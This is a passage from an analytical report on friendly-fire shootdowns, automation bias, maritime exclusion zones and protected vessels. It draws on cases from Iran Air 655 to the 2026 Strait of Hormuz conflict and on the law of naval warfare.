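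The study is better evidence that the conditions for automation bias existed than that the bias caused either shootdown. Vane had named over-trust as the problem before the research began, and Hawley's team did not measure how often crews challenged the software. The Tornado's crew might have died even if the battery had been more sceptical, because the soldiers did send an IFF query and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the software's classification.

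### Iran Air 655: correct data, wrong belief

Automation bias can't explain why the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an airliner on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

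The cruiser's Aegis combat system combined radar and IFF data and displayed the resulting tracks to the crew. The US Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the data that Aegis had recorded. They showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

The mistake seems to have started with a real signal from another aircraft. One operator reported a military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner had not sent it. The inquiry thought the operator had probably left the equipment set to the airfield's range after the airliner had flown on, and so picked up a military aircraft there. Once people were calling the contact an F-14, some reported that it was descending even though the system showed it climbing. The inquiry called this "scenario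 fulfillment", an unconscious effort to make the evidence fit what people already expect.

Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after learning of the possible threat, while also directing the fight with the gunboats. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. Its altitude did not appear on the large screens in front of the captain, so someone at a smaller console had to read it out. The inquiry did not find the crew's conduct culpable. It concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

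In this case the crew introduced the error. An automatic weapon could also have shot down the airliner, which was flying towards a warship in combat and not responding to warnings. A weapon set to fire on those two facts would have done so. For the data to save Flight 655, a rule or a person would have had to give weight to the climb and the civilian code.

### *Gettysburg*: a fault the watch didn't know about

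Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Houthi forces had been firing drones and missiles at the ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the cruiser's missile hit, and rescuers recovered both. The US Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025.

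Two systems that should have marked the jets as friendly had been failing for weeks. One was identification friend or foe (IFF), which had several kinds of intermittent fault, including out-of-date information on the displays, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The other was Link 16, a data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Air Force Times reports that it was down for about three hours that evening but came back more than two hours before the shooting.

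According to TWZ, the operators on duty did not know that IFF was not working. An unanswered IFF query is evidence of a threat only if the equipment works. Suppose nine friendly jets and one missile approach a ship, and working IFF gets a reply from 99 in every 100 friendly aircraft. A contact that doesn't reply is then about 92 per cent likely to be the missile. If IFF is broken and no contact appears to reply, the chance that any one contact is the missile stays at 10 per cent, so an operator who doesn't know about the fault would overestimate the danger roughly ninefold.

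Other information that might have corrected the mistake was missing or out of date. The *Gettysburg* was responsible for the strike group's air defence, but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen. When the Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Observers aboard believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew had labelled the two jets "unknown" rather than "friendly". The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

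At 11.25 p.m. GMT, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks on what the crew had identified as a missile, and then somebody said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute of each other, so there was very little time to prevent the second launch. The second jet's pilot lit the afterburners and put a hand on the ejection handle, but waited. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

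For almost five minutes after the first report, the battle watch captain, the officer monitoring events for the strike group, gave no order to cease fire. TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

The investigation found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not speak up forcefully enough. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes its conclusion that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The investigation also found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. The Navy replaced the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. The Washington Times (2025) describes his replacement as the end of a standard two-year tour, and the published report leaves out any punishments.

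The verdict is fair insofar as a captain is responsible for knowing whether the ship's equipment works. But the information that would have saved the jet was scattered among many people, and according to the investigation, the captain had lost track of the situation and the team was "unable to help him regain it". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mainly emphasizes poor joint training and a lack of cohesion. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some responsibility for failing to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and limited practice.

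The Navy has since found that the IFF problem affected other ships. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and introduced 15 training initiatives. The repairs may well help more than telling crews to be vigilant, since even an alert operator can't see a reply that the equipment doesn't display.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026 in Kuwait (still 1 March in Washington), friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es. CENTCOM first blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", and early rumours were that a Patriot battery or similar system had fired. But within days, according to The Aviationist, an unnamed American official told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles. Another official said this happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace.

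An unverified video of the incident appears to show the Kuwaiti fighter close to a burning F-15E. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) concludes from it that the Kuwaiti pilot was within visual range. A former F/A-18 pilot told the site that a ground controller might have directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft, but found even that hard to believe. An accidental launch could explain one loss but not three. But Iranian aircraft were a real danger at the time. That same week, a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers on their way to attack an air base.

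Both types of aircraft carry IFF. The Aviationist suggests that wrong codes or a malfunction could have contributed, but adds that Western procedures normally require a pilot to identify an aircraft by sight if other methods fail. It isn't known whether the Kuwaiti pilot tried this or what ground controllers had said.

No final finding was public by early October. In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, but the congressional tally was compiled from open sources, without access to classified assessments. The 5 October version of Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) says only that friendly fire destroyed the three jets over Kuwait. In late September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) said that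 the public information did not fully explain the misidentification. A single Kuwaiti fighter most likely shot down the jets, but the cause of the misidentification is still unknown.

### When a person adds a check

The table compares these cases with the two Patriot shootdowns.

| Case | Time to decide | Information that could have corrected the mistake | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute (British board) or under ten seconds (Hawley) | Little, because the battery was isolated | Yes |
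| F/A-18, 2003 | Seconds | A second battery's report, which was also wrong | Yes, unless the launcher fired without an order |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Correct altitude and civilian code on the ship's own system | Yes |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Enough, according to the investigation | Plenty across the strike group, but too little reached the captain | Yes, and the admiral could have intervened |
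| F-15Es, 2026 | Unknown | Probably a direct view of the aircraft | Presumably |

In nearly every case somebody could have refused to fire, so the authority to refuse is not enough. A crew also has to believe that refusing is sensible. Soldiers who think a missile is coming at them may die if they wait, while the risk of firing falls on somebody else. The Patriot units' culture of engaging early added to that pressure. Hawley argues that people must actually make the decision, not uncritically accept the software's recommendations.

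Extra time helps if people use it to look for evidence that could prove them wrong. The *Vincennes* crew had several times as long to decide as the Patriot crews, but spent much of it collecting reports that supported a false belief. On the *Gettysburg*, having more people did not add checks, because many of them shared the false belief that IFF and the data link were working.

A supervisor's ability to catch the machine's mistakes depends most on being able to consult information that the trigger rule does not measure, such as a camera picture, a flight plan or a radio call to the pilot. An operator who sees only a missile symbol has nothing on the screen to justify disagreeing with it, so approval merely repeats the software's classification. A second operator looking at the same symbol adds little. Supervisors also need to know how the system tends to fail. After the Patriot shootdowns,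 the Defense Science Board called for training with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises", which would at least give crews practice at doubting the display.

Even a good supervisor approves some mistaken engagements and rejects some correct ones. Suppose the Patriot operators in 2003 had rejected half of the mistaken engagements but also one in nine of the correct ones. They would have saved one friendly aircraft and let one ballistic missile through. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the missile would have hit.

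### People also misidentify without automation

Supporters of automation can reply that people make such mistakes without the machine too. If the reports from Kuwait are right, a pilot flying close enough to see the targets shot down three friendly aircraft in one engagement. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq even after a visual identification. The loss of an American F-16 on 4 December 2026 may be another example, but CENTCOM's assessment is preliminary. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the loss followed several Iranian drone and missile threats, and that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly.

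This is a strong argument against assuming that people are reliable, but it does not show that weapons would be safer without them. A military would need to know how often people and machines make mistakes when given the same contacts and information. Famous accidents can't provide those rates, because investigators write long reports when a supervisor approves a bad shot, while a supervisor who rejects one may leave no public record.

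A captain's misjudgement usually affects one ship, while a flaw in shared software can affect every ship that uses it, as the Navy discovered with Aegis. But engineers can correct the flaw on every ship once they find it, which they can't do with people's tendency to see what they expect.

It may therefore be useful for the machine to check the person as well. An alarm on the *Vincennes* that compared the crew's reports with Aegis's data could have warned Rogers that the aircraft reported as a descending fighter was climbing. He would still have had less than four minutes, a gunboat battle to direct and an aircraft that wasn't answering the radio, but he would have had a specific reason to doubt the reports before he fired.

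## What does drawing a line on the sea permit?

A fishing boat and a boat full of explosives may look the same on radar. An exclusion zone is partly meant to make them behave differently. A navy warns everyone to stay out of an area, expects innocent crews to obey, and then looks more closely at any vessel still inside.

Used this way, the zone warns ships away and gives the navy evidence about those that stay. A navy can also treat a ship as a target simply because it is inside the line. A captain can't tell from the zone's name which use the navy intends. The U.S. Naval War College (2013) lists labels including "warning area", "security zone" and "exclusion zone", and concedes that its own definition of such zones is "somewhat ambiguous".

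An officer enforcing an exclusion zone can treat a ship's presence there as one fact among several when deciding whether to fire, but if a weapon's only condition for firing is that a vessel is inside a geofence, the vessel's presence alone determines whether it fires.

### How much a warning tells a navy

Suppose two of the 200 vessels in an area are hostile. A navy broadcasts a warning, and 95 per cent of the 198 innocent vessels leave. About 10 innocent vessels and both hostile ones remain, so the hostile share rises from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent.

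This helps a great deal if the navy then sends a helicopter to look, because it now has 12 vessels to check instead of 200. But if the navy fires at everything inside the line, it will hit about five innocent vessels for every attacker.

The table shows how the result depends on how many innocent vessels leave. Every row assumes that both hostile vessels stay.

| Innocent vessels that leave | Innocent vessels left | Hostile share of those left |
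|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 1% |
| 80% | About 40 | 5% |
| 95% | About 10 | 17% |
| 99% | About 2 | 50% |
| 99.9% | About 0.2 (one vessel in every five such areas) | 91% |

The last two rows are hard to reach because the innocent vessels that remain are mostly ones that did not hear or understand the warning, or could not leave. Repeating the broadcast does little for a vessel with a broken radio, a crew that doesn't understand the language, or a dead engine. A patrol boat with a loudhailer might get through to the first two, but the third needs a tow.

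The hostile vessels may also leave. If one of the two does, the hostile share of the vessels remaining falls to about 9 per cent. The vessel that left can wait just outside the line, where a weapon that selects targets only by whether they are inside the zone will not attack it.

Real zones also trap people. In October 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, was concerned for more than 20,000 seafarers in the Gulf region, some of them on ships that could not leave through the Strait of Hormuz. According to its *Middle East* page, the IMO had paused a plan to evacuate about 6,000 of them.

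### From the North Sea to Nuremberg

Japan declared fairly small defensive zones during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. The zones of the First World War were much larger. In February 1915 Germany announced that it would try to destroy enemy merchant ships in the waters around Britain. It told its navy to spare any neutral ships it recognised, but warned that this would not always be possible, partly because British ships were flying neutral flags.

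The United States replied that the suspicion of false flags created "no just presumption" against every ship in the area. Warships had a right to stop and search merchant ships so that they could settle such doubts. This was a point about base rates, since a few false flags did not make most neutral flags false. By one count, Germany sank 78 British merchant ships and 82 fishing craft in the first six months. In January 1917 it dropped the distinction between neutral and enemy ships and said it would sink every ship it met in an enlarged zone.

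Britain also closed large areas of the North Sea with mines, but it gave merchant captains sailing directions through them. Neutral governments protested about detours of hundreds of miles, although none of their ships reportedly hit a British mine while passing through.

In the Second World War, German submarines again attacked without warning inside declared areas. An order of 18 January 1940 allowed such attacks in waters near the enemy coast "in which the use of mines can be pretended", so that Germany could blame mines for the sinkings. The order exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships, so submarine crews still had to identify some neutral ships even where they could sink the rest on sight.

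Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy, stood trial at Nuremberg after the war. The tribunal declined to convict him over attacks on armed British merchant ships, but it found that his order to sink neutral ships on sight inside the zones violated a 1936 protocol. The protocol required warships to put a merchant ship's crew in a place of safety before sinking the ship, unless it refused to stop or resisted search. The states that agreed to the protocol knew about the zones of 1914–18 and made no exception for them.

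The Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz had violated the law of submarine warfare, but it did not base his ten-year sentence on those violations. It cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and evidence from Admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from the first day. The winning navies had also treated a ship's presence in a zone as sufficient grounds to sink it.

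### What the manuals say

The unofficial *San Remo Manual* accepts that states will declare zones but gives the zones little legal effect. In the text the ICRC publishes, "the same body of law applies both inside and outside the zone". A zone must be no larger and last no longer than military necessity strictly requires. The state must publish the zone's limits, duration and restrictions, and must provide safe passage for neutral ships if the zone seriously obstructs the way to a neutral coast.

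The manual also lists what can make a neutral merchant ship a target, such as acting as an auxiliary to the enemy's forces, or clearly refusing to stop after a warning when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it of carrying contraband. Being in a particular place is not on the list. If there is doubt whether a vessel that is exempt from attack is helping the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. A weapon set to fire at anything inside the line would attack that vessel despite the doubt.

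Under the US Navy's legal handbook, too, a protected ship does not lose its protection by "crossing an imaginary line drawn in the ocean". A zone can still affect a lawful decision to attack. If a captain ignores repeated warnings and heads for a warship, the warship's commander may reasonably become more suspicious, but needs as much evidence before firing as outside the zone.

Lawyers disagree more about how a zone may affect neutral countries' other interests. The US Naval War College published the *Newport Manual* in 2023 to set out current customary law. Seta notes in *UNCLOS during Armed Conflict* that the *Newport Manual* differs from the *San Remo Manual* on neutral states' rights in their exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. If a navy closes an area that includes a neutral country's fishing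 grounds, the *San Remo Manual* requires due regard for that country's rights there, while the *Newport Manual* requires only due regard for the safety of navigation and overflight. The neutral country therefore has a weaker complaint about the closure under the *Newport Manual*, but the closure doesn't make its trawlers targets under either manual.

### The Falklands zones and the *Belgrano*

In 1982 Britain declared two zones around the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had invaded. The first came into force on 12 April and reached 200 nautical miles from the centre of the islands. Britain said it would treat Argentine warships and naval auxiliaries inside it as hostile. Such ships are lawful targets in a war wherever they are, so the zone served mainly as notice to Argentina of where Britain was ready to attack them.

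A total exclusion zone replaced it on 30 April. Britain said it would regard any military or civil ship or aircraft in the same area without British permission as supporting the occupation and liable to attack. Read literally, this treated unauthorized presence as enough to show support for the occupation, even for a neutral yacht that had lost its way. Few neutral ships had any reason to be near the islands, so the wording put far fewer innocent crews at risk than it would have in a busy strait.

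On 2 May the submarine *Conqueror* sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* about 35 nautical miles outside the zone, killing 323 people. The cruiser was heading west, away from the islands. British ministers had changed the rules of engagement that day to allow the attack.

Critics argued that by drawing a circle, Britain had implied that warships outside it were safe. But Britain had warned Argentina on 23 April that it would respond appropriately to any approach by Argentine forces that could threaten British operations, wherever it happened. The legal case for the attack is strong, because an enemy warship is a military objective inside or outside the circle and can turn round at any time. The cruiser's captain, Héctor Bonzo, later said that the sinking was an act of war and not a war crime. The critics have a point about clarity, because a vague warning about approaching is easier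 to overlook than a precise circle on a chart.

Five weeks later, on 8 June, Argentine aircraft bombed a tanker outside both sides' zones, although as a neutral ship it should have been safe anywhere. The Liberian-flagged *Hercules* was about 500 miles from the Falklands, sailing without cargo from the Virgin Islands towards Alaska. Days earlier, the United States had sent both governments a list of neutral ships that included it. The owners later scuttled the tanker because an unexploded bomb was still aboard.

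A weapon confined to the declared zones would not have attacked either ship. That would have been the right result for the *Hercules*, but the British would have considered the *Belgrano* a missed threat.

### The Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

A line can also make friendly forces look hostile. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies banned Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel, to protect the Kurds there. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in this no-fly zone, killing all 26 people aboard.

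One of the fighter pilots' rules made the mistake more likely. Under their orders, no friendly aircraft would enter the zone until fighters had searched it with radar. They were flying that first search, so they had reason to think that any aircraft already inside was Iraqi. But the Army's helicopters often went in earlier, and nobody had told the pilots that these two were there. Iraqi aircraft had also rarely broken the ban, so a helicopter in the zone that morning was more likely to be friendly than the rule suggested.

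Crossing the boundary also changed the IFF code that friendly aircraft were supposed to send. The helicopter crews did not know this and kept using the outside code inside the zone, so their replies did not match when the fighters queried them. The encrypted IFF mode gave at most a brief friendly response. The crews had also stayed on the radio frequency for flights outside the zone, so they could not hear the fighter pilots talking about them.

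The F-15 pilots flew past to look and mistook the Black Hawks, which carried extra fuel tanks, for Iraqi Mi-24s. The crew of an American radar aircraft had tracked the helicopters as friendly earlier that morning but did not stop the attack. The visual check failed, but it gave the pilots a chance to notice the mistake. A machine programmed to fire at any helicopter in the zone without the right code would have shot both down without a visual check.

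### How a geofence fails

A geofence can fail because the position it relies on is false or because its coordinates no longer match what their author intended. Both happened during the fighting around the Strait of Hormuz in 2026.

Satellite positioning is unreliable in a war zone. In May, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which advises merchant ships in the region, passed on industry guidance that crews crossing the strait should expect to lose it and rely on radar, their own eyes and dead reckoning (estimating position from speed, heading and time). An armed drone has the same problem. If it locates ships relative to itself, any error in its own position shifts every ship's apparent position by the same amount. Suppose the zone lies north of a line and the drone's navigation places it three miles too far north. A ferry two miles south of the line will appear to be a mile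 inside the zone.

A drone that detects the loss of its position can disable its permission to fire, but it will then fail to engage a real attacker. A false position is more dangerous because it may look normal. Relying on the positions that ships broadcast carries the same risk, since a ship whose receiver has been fed a false position will broadcast it even if the crew has no intent to deceive.

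Ships with dead engines and mines with broken cables can also drift across a line. On 26 May a navigational warning reported a suspected floating mine near the strait, according to JMIC (2026).

Ships already inside an exclusion zone when a government declares it need enough notice to leave. Britain announced its total exclusion zone two days before it took effect. A freighter doing 12 knots needs about 17 hours to cover 200 nautical miles, so two days was enough for a crew that heard the announcement promptly and had a working engine. Any change to a zone must also be sent to the weapons enforcing it. JMIC rated the threat in the strait as critical on 29 May, moderate on 20 June and severe by early August. A drone still using May's boundary in late June would have enforced it against ships officially advised that they could pass.

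Overlapping claims are the hardest failure to fix, because both sides' coordinates may be accurate and up to date. If two states at war each order ships to use a different route, a ship that obeys one disobeys the other. The *San Remo Manual* says that complying with one side's measures in a zone does not count as a harmful act against the other. A geofence can't take this into account because it measures only where the ship is, not whether the other side ordered it there.

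### Two sets of routes in the Strait of Hormuz

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz after the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February 2026. That day, JMIC's *Regional Tension* (2026) advised that messages announcing restrictions did not legally suspend transit passage, the right of ships to sail through an international strait. Iran has never ratified the UN convention that sets out this right, and it disputes that ships of every country have it.

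By late March only a few ships were crossing the strait, through a lane in Iranian waters between the islands of Qeshm and Larak. The Maritime Executive's *Two Types of Iranian Mines Detected in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign ministry said "non-hostile ships" could pass if they joined an Iranian toll system. The United States favoured a route on the other side of the strait. JMIC's *Enhanced Security* (2026) announced on 4 May that US forces had set up a security area south of the traffic separation scheme, the pair of one-way lanes that ships normally use.

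The American instructions used both kinds of rule. A notice of 29 May in JMIC's *Military Operations North of Musandam Peninsula* (2026) warned that any vessel that did not follow US directions "may be determined to be an imminent threat". The word "may" leaves the decision to an officer, so disobedience is evidence of a threat. The same notice said US forces would target any vessel they saw laying mines or supporting minelaying. This second rule is a verdict, but it depends on what a vessel does rather than where it is.

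On 20 June JMIC's *Strait of Hormuz Open* (2026) told ships that they could use the southern route day or night with their Automatic Identification System (AIS) on. AIS broadcasts a civilian ship's name, position and course by radio. Within weeks, ships on that route were under attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 7 July that Tehran had repeatedly called its own route the only safe one and was suspected of attacks near the Omani shore. Oman Observer's *Iran says stopped three oil tankers transiting Hormuz* (2026) describes the attacks as an attempt to force ships into Iranian waters, where they would have to pay.

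Many crews then switched AIS off. JMIC (2026) noted in late July that a "notable portion" of ships were crossing without it. Schuler (2026) reports in *U.S. Rejects Iran's Mine Claim as Hormuz Shipping Threat Remains Severe* that in September, US forces said they were helping about 20 ships a day through the southern route, while AIS data showed only six passages a day. If both counts cover the same traffic, about seven in ten ships were not broadcasting. A crew that fears attack has reason to stop broadcasting its position, so a missing signal was very weak evidence that a ship was hostile. A weapon that treated it as suspicious would have flagged most of the merchant ships on the route.

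Iran also keeps a "non-compliance list" of ships that it accuses of breaking its rules, and added 26 tugboats to it in late November. UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British agency that collects reports from merchant ships, found that about 43 per cent of the vessels involved in incidents were on the list (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Confirms More Than 150 Ship Incidents*). We can't tell whether listed ships run a higher risk without knowing what share of all traffic they make up.

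### The evidence of mining in the spring

Early reports of Iranian mines conflicted. Around 11 March, two unnamed sources said Iran had laid about a dozen, and one said the locations of most were known, according to The Jerusalem Post. President Trump wrote that week that the United States had "no reports" of mines, and when a reporter asked whether there were any, he replied "We don't think so" (ABC News, 2026). By 23 March, American officials were telling CBS that US intelligence had detected at least a dozen. Both reports of a dozen mines may come from the same intelligence, so the second may not independently confirm the first.

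Official sources were slower to confirm the mines. On 14 April JMIC cited media reports that mines were present and told ships to treat the normal lanes as potentially dangerous until someone had verified the locations. Three days later, the US Navy said in an advisory carried by Al-Monitor (2026) that the threat in those lanes was "not fully understood". By June the ship insurer Steamship Mutual was passing on JMIC advice that referred to confirmed mine locations and continuing clearance.

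In late August Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said that American forces had spent months clearing Iranian mines from the traffic separation scheme. So Iran very likely did lay mines there, though most of the evidence comes from one side in the war and the number of mines is still uncertain. Clearing the main lanes did not make the whole strait safe. JMIC had warned earlier that month of drifting or uncharted mines, and the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO said that clearance was "not sufficient on its own" to restore normal shipping (Schuler (2026), in *INTERTANKO*).

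### Iran's claims that tankers hit mines

Since July, Iran has repeatedly said that ships using unauthorised routes have hit mines. That month, the Revolutionary Guards, which control Iran's naval operations in the Gulf, said two supertankers had been disabled in a mined corridor after switching off their navigation systems and ignoring warnings (bne IntelliNews' *Iran's IRGC says two supertankers struck and disabled in mined Hormuz corridor* (2026)).

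In September the Guards said that the Panama-flagged tanker *El Gaia* had hit a mine and caught fire while trying to cross. CENTCOM called this false and said that an Iranian missile had disabled the tanker in August and an Iranian drone had hit it again in September while it sat off Oman. Both are parties to the war, so neither account is independent. If CENTCOM is right, the second attack hit a ship that could not have left under its own power.

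The claims became more frequent in the autumn. On 21 November Iran's navy reported that a tanker had hit a mine in a restricted area east of the strait. The same day, UKMTO issued two reports of unidentified projectiles hitting a tanker, one in the stern and the other in the engine room. The reports may describe two attacks on one ship. According to gCaptain's *Two Tanker Incidents Reported Near Oman; Vessel Hit Mine East Of Hormuz* (2026), Reuters could not verify the Iranian account or match it to either report. Three days later the Guards said a cargo ship supported by US military aircraft had hit a mine while trying to cross secretly (Press TV's *IRGC Navy renews warning as cargo vessel strikes mine* (2026)).

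The Guards then claimed that five tankers had hit mines on 1 December alone. Iran's navy separately reported one tanker hitting a mine that day and another early on 2 December. It said the second had entered a prohibited area with its identification and navigation systems off. Photographs from Oman show smoke rising from a vessel in the strait on 2 December, so a ship probably was on fire, but they do not show the cause. The IMO's register lists a gas carrier, the *Glasgow*, as struck by an unidentified projectile the same day, but no one has established that this was the ship the navy meant. gCaptain's *Iran Says Tanker Catches Fire After Hitting Sea Mine* (2026) notes that maritime security agencies often report projectiles where Iran reports mines, and generally report fewer incidents than the Guards do.

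Some of the missing incidents may be real. The IMO has said that ships in the "shadow fleet", which carry oil in ways meant to avoid sanctions, tend not to report attacks (Shehadi (2026), in *Attacks on ships in Strait of Hormuz*). That could explain why the Guards' total is higher, but not why the two sides describe different causes.

Independent agencies have confirmed damage to many ships, but these reports contain no independent confirmation that a mine caused it. By 3 December the IMO had confirmed 151 incidents and the deaths of 26 seafarers since the war began. Fifty-eight of the incidents occurred in October and November. Traffic had recovered to 339 passages in the week to 25 November, still about 65 per cent below the pre-war level.

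The attacks have continued. On 5 December UKMTO reported that a projectile had set fire to a tanker 18 nautical miles east of Fujairah, in the United Arab Emirates, and that the crew were safe (gCaptain's *Tanker Struck By Unidentified Projectile Off UAE* (2026)). The next day the Guards said that another tanker had hit a mine on an unauthorised route east of the strait. Sputnik's *IRGC Says Oil Tanker Strikes Mine in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a Russian state media report, cites no source but the Guards.

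Responsibility depends partly on what hit the ship. If a mine hit one of these tankers, probably nobody chose that ship, and Iran would have to show that it had given proper notice and that ships had what the *San Remo Manual* calls "safe and convenient alternative routes". A lane open only to ships that Iran approves, and that pay, is unlikely to qualify. If a missile or drone hit the tanker, someone probably chose to attack it, and using the wrong route is not a lawful reason to attack a neutral ship. Falsely blaming a mine would hide that choice, as the German order of January 1940 was meant to do. The evidence on *El Gaia* points that way if CENTCOM's account is accurate, but nobody has published enough about most of the other ships to tell.

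## Why do fishing boats, research ships and vessels in distress look like threats?

A protected vessel is a ship that the law of naval warfare protects from attack or capture while it keeps to its innocent role. Its protection depends on what the crew is doing, such as catching fish, studying the seabed or picking up survivors. Sensors measure how a vessel moves, what it transmits and roughly what it looks like, and all three activities can resemble preparations for an attack in those respects.

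### What the law protects

In April 1898, days after the United States began to blockade Cuba, American warships captured two Spanish-flagged fishing boats sailing home with live fish aboard. The crews, three men on one boat and six on the other, were unarmed and had not heard of the war. A Florida court approved the captures, and the boats were auctioned for $490 and $800.

In *The Paquete Habana* (1900), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled both captures unlawful. The majority traced a custom of sparing fishermen back to orders that Henry IV of England gave his admirals in 1403 and 1406. It held that coastal fishing boats were exempt from capture while they were unarmed and "honestly pursuing their peaceful calling". A boat lost the exemption if it gave the enemy help or information, and military necessity could override it. The exemption did not cover ships that hunted whales or caught cod for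 salting on the high seas. Chief Justice Fuller, one of three dissenters, objected that these exceptions left a very narrow rule that required "a careful examination of the facts". The court had nearly two years and a full record of the voyages to make that examination.

Delegates at The Hague signed *Hague Convention (XI)* (1907) on 18 October 1907, the same day as the convention on mines. It bars the capture of vessels used exclusively for coastal fishing, small boats in local trade, and ships on scientific missions. Fishing boats lose this protection as soon as they take any part in hostilities. In return, governments agreed not to use such boats for military purposes "while preserving their peaceful appearance".

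Both texts concern capture, in which a crew loses its boat but usually survives. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) exempts some enemy vessels from attack, including small coastal fishing boats, small boats in local coastal trade, coastal rescue craft, ships on scientific missions, lifeboats and vessels that have surrendered. It does not exempt research ships that collect data "of likely military applications".

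A large deep-sea trawler isn't on the list. A navy may capture an enemy trawler, but like any merchant ship it remains a civilian object that nobody may attack unless it becomes a military objective. The manual's drafters found it hard to agree on when that happens. *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (Doswald-Beck, 1995), the published explanation of the text, lists acts they considered, such as refusing to stop, resisting search, carrying arms and joining the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining effort". The last two were among those that needed thorough discussion.

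Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states must require their captains to help anyone they find in danger of being lost at sea, and to go "with all possible speed" to people who need rescue, as far as they reasonably can. After a battle, the Second Geneva Convention requires both sides to search for the shipwrecked without delay. Rescuers may therefore have to hurry towards places where warships are expecting another attack.

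An exempt vessel must keep to its normal role, submit to identification and inspection, and obey orders to stop or move out of the way. If it breaks one of these conditions, a navy may attack it under the *San Remo Manual* only if diverting or capturing it isn't feasible and no other means of control is available. The breach must also be grave enough that the vessel is, or may reasonably seem to be, a military objective, and the expected civilian harm must not be disproportionate. The navy must first warn a hospital ship and, where appropriate, give it time to comply.

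A patrol ship's crew can work through these steps, but a mine cannot order a boat to stop, so nobody finds out whether the boat would have obeyed. The condition is better read as applying to the officers, who chose a weapon that could only explode. If it applied to the mine, a government could argue that capture is never "feasible", which would make the condition meaningless.

### How innocent work resembles an attack

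A fishing boat may spend hours over one patch of sea, then turn sharply to follow a shoal, as a scout watching a harbour might. Crews setting crab pots drop a line of heavy objects overboard, as a minelayer does. International rules require AIS, which broadcasts a ship's identity and position, on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. That leaves out most small fishing boats, and some skippers switch theirs off to hide a good spot from rivals. A trawler with its net down is slow to obey an order to leave, because the crew must first haul in the net or cut it away.

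Research ships survey the seabed by sailing in parallel lines, much as a warship searches for mines or submarines. They tow long cables of instruments, stop to lower equipment over the side and leave buoys behind. From a distance, some of this work could look like minelaying to a navy that has threatened to fire on minelayers, as US forces did in the Strait of Hormuz.

A research ship's status may remain unclear even with better observation, because the same map of the seabed can help a biologist and a submarine captain. Advance notice is more useful. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1900 that governments usually told other powers about scientific expeditions, though the ships' exemption from capture did not depend on this notice. A navy could add notified ships and their routes to a weapon's instructions, if the weapon could recognise those ships.

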